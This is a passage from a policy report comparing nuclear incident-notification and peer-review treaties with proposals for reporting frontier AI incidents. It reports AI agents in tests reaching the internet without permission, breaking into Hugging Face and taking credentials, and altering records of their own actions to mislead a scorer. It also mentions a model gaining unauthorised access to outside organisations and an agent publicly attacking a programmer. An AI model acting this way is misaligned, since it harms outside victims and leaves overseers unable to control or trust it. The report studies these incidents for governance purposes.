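The remaining test is whether the event could matter for the safety of another state, and the nuclear wording is as vague for AI as it was for ruthenium in 2017. Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris and users worldwide, and the agents took credentials from its servers in four regions. Yet in October the European Commission was still trying to find out whether OpenAI's breach, or a similar one by Anthropic's models, had affected any organisation based in the EU. In July an American official could have concluded in good faith that no other country had suffered significant harm, and so sent no notification.

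Article 2 of the 1986 convention requires a state to send a first message "forthwith" to the states at risk and to the IAEA. But even if the official had decided to notify, the government would have depended on OpenAI for the facts, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July. A similar rule for AI would therefore have warned other states about a day earlier at most. Warning them sooner would have required OpenAI's staff to treat an agent's unauthorised internet access in May as reportable in itself, before the agents had harmed any outsider.

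Most of the eight kinds of data listed in Article 5 also apply to AI incidents, including the time and nature of the event, the activity involved, the cause, the results of monitoring and the protective measures. OpenAI's statement of 21 July covered the activity, the models involved and a preliminary cause. For an AI incident, the "character of the release" would be what the agents can do and which accounts and data they reached, and OpenAI supplied part of this on 28 July. The forecast of how the release will behave would cover whether any agents or copies of the model are still at large. OpenAI stated on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the attack. Weather and water conditions have no real equivalent.

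The treaty would have helped most with follow-up questions, which article 6 obliges a party to answer promptly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report appeared almost five weeks later. In the meantime, a government that wanted to check its own hospitals or banks had no right to an answer.

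### What developers must report to regulators

The existing duties bind companies, and the recipients are regulators. The main rules that apply to frontier AI are these:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55 | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
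| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

In the EU, article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models, to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the harms that make an incident serious under the law are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

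*EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practitioner's guide, sets out a separate duty in article 73, with fixed deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. It applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in uses such as hiring or medical devices. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on this duty leaves out general-purpose models. For those models, the deadlines in days come from the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the remaining harms. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. For OpenAI that was 20 July, so a report was due by 25 July, although the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August.

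The EU duty may not cover incidents that involve only unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part in the break-in, which is a reason to treat the incident as covered. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

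The American state laws set a higher bar. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, show that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words. Most of the definition requires actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

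In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The August investigation settled much of that question by finding that agents had altered records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke deception, so that condition is probably met too. The hardest condition to establish is the higher risk of catastrophe, because the incident caused no injuries and limited financial loss. California officials said that the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research institute on AI governance. The deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, given in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), therefore never applied.

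None of these rules requires one country to notify another. The EU comes closest, because one report to the AI Office serves 27 countries. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act only lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, a report goes to a state agency, and some state laws restrict what that agency may pass on about companies' internal use of AI. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Most countries that an escaped agent could reach have no incident reports of their own to send or receive.

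### How the EU has used its powers

Two later OpenAI incidents show how much say the company still has over reporting. In one, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. In the other, agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI filed a report, but outside researchers had found the problem first. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies in practice decide how, when and what to report.

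In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the requests. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

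The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they could begin in December or slip to January, though a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales. A case would be legally difficult because the AI Act exempts research. The Commission could treat the breaches as failures to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the law reaches that far, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October. If those lawyers are right, a company could have to tell the EU about a breach by a model on sale but not about the same breach by a stronger model in its laboratory.

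### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him comparing it to other cross-border activity and calling for more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

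The US and Chinese governments nonetheless both confirmed the channel. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". Each also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Chinese summary was one page long and gave few details.

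In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were developing it and that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. So, publicly at least, the agreement had no definition of a serious incident, no deadline and no list of what a warning must contain.

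The channel links only two capitals and, unlike the 1986 treaty, has no relay like the IAEA to inform other countries. If an American AI agent damaged a power company in Kenya, an incident line to Beijing would not help the Kenyans. The reference to national security may narrow the channel's scope further, since the break-in at Hugging Face was a crime against a private company and not obviously a threat to China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow. The EU may try something wider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal.

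### Designing a trigger

The nuclear treaty could leave "radiological safety significance" undefined because every country can measure radiation in the same units, even though governments disagree about thresholds. AI harm has no common unit, so more depends on how a treaty defines the incidents that require notification.

The most detailed attempt is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew on rules for disease outbreaks, finance, aviation and nuclear accidents to write eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response:

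1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. Some events call for escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer.
4. Related incidents with the same root cause within a set period count together.
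5. Harm of a recognised kind has reached one of the top two of five severity levels.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss has exposed a weakness that may exist in other systems or countries.

An assessor works through the list in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (states must coordinate), alert (states should share information), or discard.

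The team applied the criteria to ten cases. Five led to escalation: a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, an influence campaign paid for by Russian military intelligence, and a Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two led to an alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its work. The team discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role, a military targeting system, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

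Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to only ten cases and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. Their list of faults in existing law is more useful. Both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, although the developer who sees a dangerous event usually cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere. Both also assess incidents one at a time, which misses cumulative harm. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have met a threshold. Some EU terms are too vague to apply quickly, while California's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage are clear but exclude most serious incidents.

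For comparison, EU rules for banks' computer failures use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two member states. An official can apply the last, a cross-border test, by counting the states affected.

The last problem is that reporting rules assume an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in their conversations with ChatGPT. Such harm occurs across borders every week, so a cross-border threshold for notification would be met either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead. That seems right for regulators, but it belongs in routine statistics, not in emergency warnings between states.

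The July breach, which came after these tests, would have led to escalation under the third criterion because the developer had plainly lost control of its agents. But the category is not always this easy to apply. The team also classed an agent's attack on a programmer as loss of control, and that incident produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the person running the agent or the model behind it. Gomez and colleagues modelled the immediate triggers on the World Health Organization's rule that a state must report any case of smallpox. That rule works because a laboratory can confirm smallpox. No test confirms loss of control, and Arnold and Llerena criticise existing laws for relying on terms such as "loss of control" and "deception", which developers can dispute for weeks. A trigger based on facts in a log would be quicker to apply, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission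 or entering someone else's computer.

The EU's radiological system, ECURIE, suggests another approach, since it is triggered when a government decides to protect its own population. An AI version would require a report whenever a developer halts a test, quarantines a model or revokes an agent's access for safety reasons. OpenAI's security staff did something close to this on 5 July, six days before the agents were running commands at Hugging Face. Such a rule would have produced a report before any outsider was harmed. It would also produce many trivial reports, and a developer might hesitate to halt a test if that meant paperwork. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by asking for a bare notice first, with details later or only if officials want them. Articles 2 and 5 of the nuclear treaty divide reporting in the same way. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic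 reports.

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI argues for the same extension of scope. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and not in a product. It also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and "safe harbour" trials to protect companies that report early and candidly. Aviation investigators have long examined near misses without assigning blame. The nuclear treaty does not cover near misses, but the case for including them is stronger for AI. A near miss at a reactor mainly concerns reactors of the same design, whereas AI companies train their models in similar ways, and OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach comparable abilities soon.

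A common scale of severity might help governments decide which incidents deserve attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed shared severity levels for AI incidents to the United Nations Security Council. Experience with the nuclear INES scale supports using such levels to inform the public but not to trigger notification, since Japan's ratings of Fukushima lagged far behind events. The scale would also need changes to work for AI. When Gomez and colleagues scored the fake images and the psychological harm, neither reached the fourth of five levels in any category, because the scale described such harms poorly and could not add up moderate scores across categories. Governments could agree on levels for the theft of data or the failure of a power grid much sooner than on levels for manipulation.

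### What could replace fallout as an outside signal

Fallout from Chernobyl reached air filters in Sweden, but the traces of an AI incident are mostly in the developer's records. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which the company that can see the danger has the least reason to report it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe what at each stage before anyone writes the rule for what triggers a response.

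The victim comes closest to the Swedish filter that picked up fallout from Chernobyl. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems, stopped it and disclosed it publicly, which gave OpenAI's investigators something to match their findings against. But Hugging Face is a skilled technology company that used AI models of its own to reconstruct the attack. A hospital or a town council might have noticed nothing. In two of the four other accounts they used, the agents only read the contents, and owners can easily miss intrusions that change nothing.

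Attribution is the larger weakness. Isotopes and wind records can reveal which country a radioactive release came from, but a break-in by software does not reveal its origin in this way, and the agents worked partly through other people's accounts. Until 21 July, the outside world knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents, so that a victim could trace one to the company responsible. This would help with accidents at cooperative companies, but people who use agents for crime or espionage would try to remove any identifying marks.

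Other outsiders fill part of the gap. Researchers found the agents on the German wiki before OpenAI or the AI Office did, and government evaluators have disclosed some recent incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, which had left no signal in any developer's systems. The most useful permanent addition would probably be requiring companies that host servers and accounts to report signs of agent attacks, because these companies see many victims at once. None of these sources would have detected what OpenAI's staff saw in May. Outsiders can learn of an escape that stays inside a company's own network only if the company reports it, just as they depend on the operator to report a near miss at a reactor.

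### What a report gives away

A nuclear notification rarely helps anyone cause another accident, but a report on an AI break-in may describe weaknesses in software that thousands of organisations still use. A reader could exploit them before the supplier repairs them. The July agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI privately informed the supplier of the affected software and published a general account, then a fuller one five weeks later. Its August report contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's earlier report did.

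The order of disclosure matters more for AI incidents than for radiation, because technical details can help an attacker. Every government can safely be told at once that an escape has happened, when it happened, what kinds of systems are affected and whom to contact. Technical details should go first to the supplier and the organisations at risk, and to others after the repair. A treaty could allow for this with little change, since the nuclear convention already works in two stages and allows for confidential information. But confidentiality would depend on every recipient, and a system like the IAEA's would send alerts to more than a hundred states, some of which run hacking operations.

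Incident reports also reveal what AI systems can do. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its models could carry out long attacks on real systems without guidance. Both facts would be valuable to a rival government. Companies also worry about competitors, and Arnold and Llerena argue that any reporting duty needs clear confidentiality rules. The European Commission has tried to reduce another deterrent by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

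The 1986 treaty avoided the worst of this problem by leaving out nuclear weapons. This was possible because power reactors and warheads are different objects in different places. The same frontier model, however, can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. An exemption for military systems would therefore be hard to define, and a state could use it to avoid reporting almost any incident.

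## Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments wrote the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make accidents less likely, whereas a duty to notify helps other states only after something has gone wrong. About every three years, each party reports on how it keeps its nuclear power plants safe, and the other parties read the report, ask questions and discuss it at a review meeting. Delegations are also supposed to describe significant events since the last meeting, so other governments can learn of a near miss, though the news may be three years old.

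### Principles instead of technical standards

Negotiations on the convention began as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Foreign experts could now examine Soviet-designed reactors closely, and they found weaknesses in the designs, the operators' safety management and the regulatory authorities. In the Swedish nuclear training company KSU's background paper *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2006), Lars Högberg, who headed Sweden's nuclear regulator from 1989 to 1999, traces the treaty to a 1991 IAEA conference. A diplomatic conference adopted the text in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996.

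The preamble, in the official text printed in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety* (1999), describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention" and commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed safety standards. It also reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Article 9 places prime responsibility within that state on the licence holder, the company with permission to run the plant.

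The main obligations are broad. Article 7 requires laws, licensing, inspection and enforcement. Article 8 requires a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, effectively separated from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Article 17 requires governments to assess the risks of a site and consult neighbouring countries that a new plant could affect. Article 18 requires "defence in depth", several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not release radioactive material. None of these articles sets a numerical standard, such as the height of a sea wall or how long a plant must cope without outside power.

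Article 6, on existing plants, is the most demanding. A party must review these plants and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of its energy needs and the social and economic effects. A government can therefore comply and still run an old reactor for years.

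Officials told the US Government Accountability Office that they had designed the treaty to attract as many countries as possible, especially those with potentially unsafe reactors in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union (*Nuclear Safety*, 2010). Strict standards might have kept out the countries whose reactors worried their neighbours. Another reason to avoid strict standards, according to Högberg, is that governments tend to meet a fixed minimum and stop, whereas broad principles leave room to press every country to improve, whatever its starting point.

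This succeeded in attracting members. By April 2026 the treaty had 98 parties, and Iran was the only country with a working nuclear power plant that had not joined. But the treaty covers only civil power plants on land, which leaves out military reactors and fuel reprocessing plants such as Mayak. It provides for no inspectors and no sanctions. If parties disagree about what it requires, article 29 requires only that they consult one another at a meeting. The Early Notification Convention offers more for settling disputes, even with its opt-outs.

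### One review cycle

The tenth review cycle, which ended in April 2026, used rules from a later revision of the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023). France's participation shows how these rules work in practice.

About nineteen months before each review meeting, the parties divide into country groups, seven for the 2026 meeting. They rank countries by number of reactors and spread the largest fleets across the groups, so that every group includes countries with many reactors, few reactors and none. They also elect officers for each group from countries outside it, including a coordinator, who sorts the written questions, and a rapporteur, who writes up the group's conclusions.

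Article 5 requires each party to submit a national report on how it has carried out every obligation. Reports were due on 1 September 2025, and France's nuclear regulator filed on 28 August, according to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The guidelines ask governments to write these reports as self-assessments and to involve the plant operators. The US regulator prepared its report with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body.

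The parties then had until 15 December to submit written questions through a restricted website. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that French staff, mostly from the regulator's regional offices, sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions, which the regulator and the operators answered together. The parties had to answer by 16 March. Meanwhile, each rapporteur drafted a review of every country in the group and let that country comment on it.

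The country groups met in Vienna during the first week of the meeting, which ran from 13 to 24 April. Each group had five days of sessions and had to cover two or three countries a day. France presented on 17 April, with speakers from the regulator and from the operator EDF. Any party may watch such a session, but a country from another group may join the discussion only if it has sent substantive written questions or comments in time.

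At the end, the group agrees on a country review report that sorts its findings into four kinds. A Good Practice is a proven measure that few other countries have adopted. An Area of Good Performance is work that deserves praise but may be common elsewhere. A Challenge is a difficult task or a weakness that the country needs to remedy, and a Suggestion is an action needed to carry out the treaty better. France's group credited the country with one Good Practice, an industry plan to anticipate its need for skilled staff, and nine Areas of Good Performance. It also identified two issues for the regulator: examining several licence applications at once, and deciding whether old reactors can run beyond 60 years.

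The group decides by consensus, and the country under review is a member, so its delegation can hold out against a criticism that everyone else supports.

In the final plenary, the rapporteurs summarise the findings on each country, the country may reply, and other parties may comment. Under article 25, the parties must also adopt a public summary by consensus. It lists the countries that failed to submit a report but, under the guidelines, does not link safety concerns to named countries. At the next meeting, each country reports what it has done about earlier recommendations. France and the others will do so in April 2029. Article 21 allows no more than three years between meetings, but the pandemic forced the parties to merge the eighth and ninth, so six years passed between the 2017 meeting and the joint one in 2023.

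Article 27 protects commercial secrets, security information and personal data, and its third paragraph makes the content of the review debates confidential. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) also forbid any sound recording of the country groups. Journalists may attend the opening plenary and the adoption of the summary. The IAEA publishes each national report within 90 days of the meeting unless the government concerned objects.

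### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

In its 2010 national report, Japan told the other parties that it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) concludes that Japan had fallen short on the independence of its regulator (article 8) and on safe siting (article 17). Other governments had no power to make Japan comply, and the review had relied on Japan's own account of its compliance.

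At the fifth review meeting, the month after the Fukushima accident, the parties decided to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012 on the lessons of the accident and the effectiveness of the treaty (Dutch government, 2011). Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and expert reviews compulsory, and the IAEA put forward similar ideas. China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

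In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a narrower change, a new paragraph in article 18 that would require countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases causing long-term off-site contamination. Most importantly, the paragraph ended with the requirement that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out improvements. At the sixth review meeting, in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to call a diplomatic conference on the proposal.

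Most European governments supported the amendment. For years they had required owners to keep upgrading old reactors, and an EU directive of July 2014 contained similar objectives. American officials argued that some older plants would have to close because modern equipment would cost too much or would not fit. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* cites industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. According to Hibbs, reactor makers also had a commercial concern. Some designs hold a melted core inside the reactor vessel and others catch it underneath, and each maker worried that the parties might later interpret the amendment in a way that favoured a competitor.

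Some opponents argued that an amendment would need ratification by three-quarters of the parties and would bind only the states that ratified it. A 2005 amendment to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material had still not taken effect ten years later because too few states had ratified it. Diplomats also said that a more punishing treaty could put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Russia, which had asked for compulsory reviews in 2011, was by then among the opponents.

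Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, chaired the preparatory talks. He concluded that the parties would never reach consensus on the amendment and proposed a declaration instead. In his opening statement, annexed to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), he warned that splitting safety rules into two tiers would be "a clear loss". On 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus.

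The declaration contains three principles. New plants should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early releases or releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Governments should assess existing plants regularly throughout their lives against the same objective and promptly make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. National rules should take account of the IAEA's standards. The parties also agreed to report on these principles at future review meetings.

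*International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, from the Swiss regulator ENSI, presents this as a success. ENSI's director, Hans Wanner, points out that the declaration is more specific than the Swiss text about early and large releases. He also argues that winning a vote would have been counterproductive, because the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify, leaving a large share of the world's reactors exempt. France's regulator called the outcome a setback that did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations.

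The French reading is more convincing for old reactors. Article 6 had required "reasonably practicable" improvements since 1996, and article 14 already called for safety assessments throughout a plant's life. The declaration gave those duties a clearer aim, but the Swiss sentence would have reduced the discretion that "reasonably practicable" allows, which its opponents had fought to keep.

### Sending experts into plants and regulators

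The treaty's reviewers work from documents and presentations in Vienna. Several other reviews put people on the spot:

| Review | Who reviews | What they examine | Is it compulsory? | Are findings public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other governments | A national report | Yes, for parties | Only in part |
| OSART (Operational Safety Review Team) | Experts led by the IAEA | The running of one plant | No, the state invites them | Usually |
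| IRRS (Integrated Regulatory Review Service) | Regulators from other states, led by the IAEA | A country's regulator and safety laws | No, but EU members must invite an outside review at least every ten years | Usually |
| WANO (World Association of Nuclear Operators) | Staff of other operators | The running of one plant | A condition of membership | No |
| EU topical peer review | Regulators of other member states | One safety subject across many plants | Yes, every six years | Yes |

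The IAEA has run OSART missions since 1983. A team spends about three weeks at a plant, watching shifts, reading maintenance records and interviewing staff, so it can notice when workers skip a procedure that looks perfect in a national report. A smaller team normally returns after a year or so to see what the plant has done about the recommendations. IRRS missions apply the same method to regulators, for instance by accompanying inspectors.

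Operators founded WANO in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Its reviewers run similar plants and know where colleagues cut corners. Its reviews are the most secret, since the findings go to the operator and not to the public. WANO also reviews new plants before they start up, but its *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that managers had no practical guidelines for preparing, conducting and following up these reviews. The lack of guidelines matters most for countries new to nuclear power, such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye, which were all building their first plants in April 2026.

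The EU's stress tests, which followed Fukushima, were more specific. Regulators told operators to calculate how each plant would cope with earthquakes and floods worse than its designers had assumed, and with a complete loss of power or cooling. Teams from other countries then checked the national results and visited every participating country. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that nearly all plants needed improvements. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Since 2017 the EU has run topical peer reviews, first of how countries manage ageing reactors and then of fire protection.

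National reports under the treaty also describe how a country has responded to these expert missions, and France's review group praised the country's commitment to OSART visits. Högberg considers this one of the treaty's most useful effects, because countries are now expected to invite the experts, who work in more detail than a review meeting can.

The effect of an expert mission depends on what the host country does afterwards. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007 and advised the government to clarify the regulator's role in relation to a second safety body. When the tsunami struck in 2011, the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan did not create an independent one until 2012.

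### Participation in the tenth review

The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) gives detailed figures for the April meeting:

- 87 of the 98 parties attended, and 79 of them presented their reports.
- 13 parties submitted no national report, and 11 others submitted theirs late, including China.
- 33 parties asked no written questions.
- The parties asked 5,481 written questions in all and received answers to 5,402, of which 156 came late.
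- The country groups recorded 22 Good Practices, 207 Areas of Good Performance, 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions.

None of the thirteen countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, and of the 33 that asked no questions, only Mexico runs one. The countries whose reactors could cause an accident therefore mostly took part. But a foreign accident can harm states without reactors, even though they had no say, and written questions are their chance to press a neighbour. The president's two predecessors had also complained of partial participation. More worryingly, Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three countries that did not answer the written questions they received.

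Governments answered more than 98 per cent of the questions, a high rate for a process with no penalties. This shows that they take the questions seriously enough to reply, but not whether the replies were frank or led to changes at any plant. Many Challenges come from countries' own reports, so the 57 Suggestions, fewer than one for each country that presented, are probably a better guide to how much criticism the groups add.

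Consensus also shaped what the public could read. The summary records that "one" party could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. That party was plainly Ukraine, whose Zaporizhzhia plant Russia occupies. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia by name, but the summary's main text does not mention the occupation. A footnote refers readers to a separate report for the statements of those who disagreed about the plant.

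### Whether reviews have made plants safer

Severe accidents are too rare for accident statistics to show whether peer review makes nuclear plants safer. Even a large improvement could go unnoticed for decades, and one disaster at Fukushima proves little about the reviews of other countries. Researchers have to look for intermediate signs, such as stronger regulators, better equipment or recommendations that plants have carried out.

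Högberg makes the best case for the treaty. In the first three review meetings, from 1999 to 2005, the parties pressed countries whose regulators were weak or too close to the owners of the plants, and later meetings found substantial progress in many of them. But during those years, Central and Eastern European countries were also preparing to join the EU, and Western governments and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development were helping to improve their reactors. Sweden, for example, worked directly with Lithuania on the Ignalina plant. Högberg accepts that the treaty was often only one of several causes. Högberg also wrote as a supporter of the treaty and had led the regulator of a country that pushed for it.

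The GAO surveyed 64 of the treaty's parties in 2009 and 2010, and 32 completed the survey. The auditors also interviewed officials from 17 countries. Most respondents found the treaty useful, especially the duties to maintain an independent regulator and to write a national report. The officials were judging a process they ran, so their answers are evidence of satisfaction rather than of safer plants. Half of the respondents said that the lack of performance measures limited the treaty's usefulness. The GAO recommended adding such measures to national reports so that readers could follow a country's progress from one meeting to the next. It also found that fewer countries had been publishing their reports since 2005. Less than a year after the GAO published these findings, the Fukushima accident exposed the gap between Japan's report and its practice.

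Hibbs judged in 2015 that the treaty may have raised standards but that its success "can't really be quantified". In 2026 the parties commissioned a survey on effectiveness, but the survey covers the treaty's procedures, mainly the changes made in the latest cycle.

The effects of the stress tests are easier to trace, because the tests identified particular shortcomings at particular reactors, and Grossi told the 2015 conference that countries had since introduced additional safety measures as a result. Much of this was due to the shock of Fukushima, which made governments willing to spend. But the tests gave outsiders a list to check the work against, which the treaty's summaries have never done.

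### Sanctions, secrecy and candour

Critics of the treaty say peer pressure is too weak to bring about real improvements. A government can miss the deadline, ignore a Suggestion or describe its regulator as independent when it is not, and the worst it faces is an uncomfortable session in Vienna that the public will not hear about. Their best example is Japan, where the reviewers could not detect a false self-assessment from the documents.

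Defenders reply that compulsory requirements would keep some nuclear countries out of the treaty, and the fate of the Swiss amendment supports them. Högberg also thinks the pressure works because safety experts, not diplomats, do most of the talking. An engineer who has to explain the same weakness to respected colleagues at two meetings in a row may push harder for funding at home than one whose government is contesting a fine.

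A further argument for secrecy is that officials will admit less if they expect their admissions to appear in the press or in court. This is plausible, and WANO's system depends on it, but it is hard to test because outsiders cannot compare what delegations say in private with what they publish. Confidential discussion also failed to reveal the weaknesses of Japan's regulator before 2011, while regulators in the stress tests reported serious shortcomings even though they published their results. However, the tests mostly covered equipment and calculations. People may be less willing to speak publicly about a colleague's mistake or pressure from a manager, and WANO's secrecy probably helps most with these subjects.

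A government can also publish its own results while the discussion stays private. France did so on 5 May 2026, eleven days after the meeting closed, listing its group's praise and the two issues its regulator has to deal with.

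## Outside review of frontier AI developers and their regulators

Nuclear reviews examine a country's regulation or the running of a single plant, depending on who organises them. A review of frontier AI could likewise examine a state's regulation, a company's safety practice or a particular model. Four existing arrangements cover parts of this:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they look at | What they produce |
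|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes of nine countries and the EU | Models and ways of testing them | Joint tests and guidance |
| OECD reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code | Companies that volunteer | Their own safety practice | Published self-reports |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Threats and weaknesses in models | Confidential exchanges between members |
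| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Each company's controls on its models | External audits, with no completion date |

None of the four covers how a state regulates AI, which is the main subject of the nuclear treaty.

### Reviewing a state

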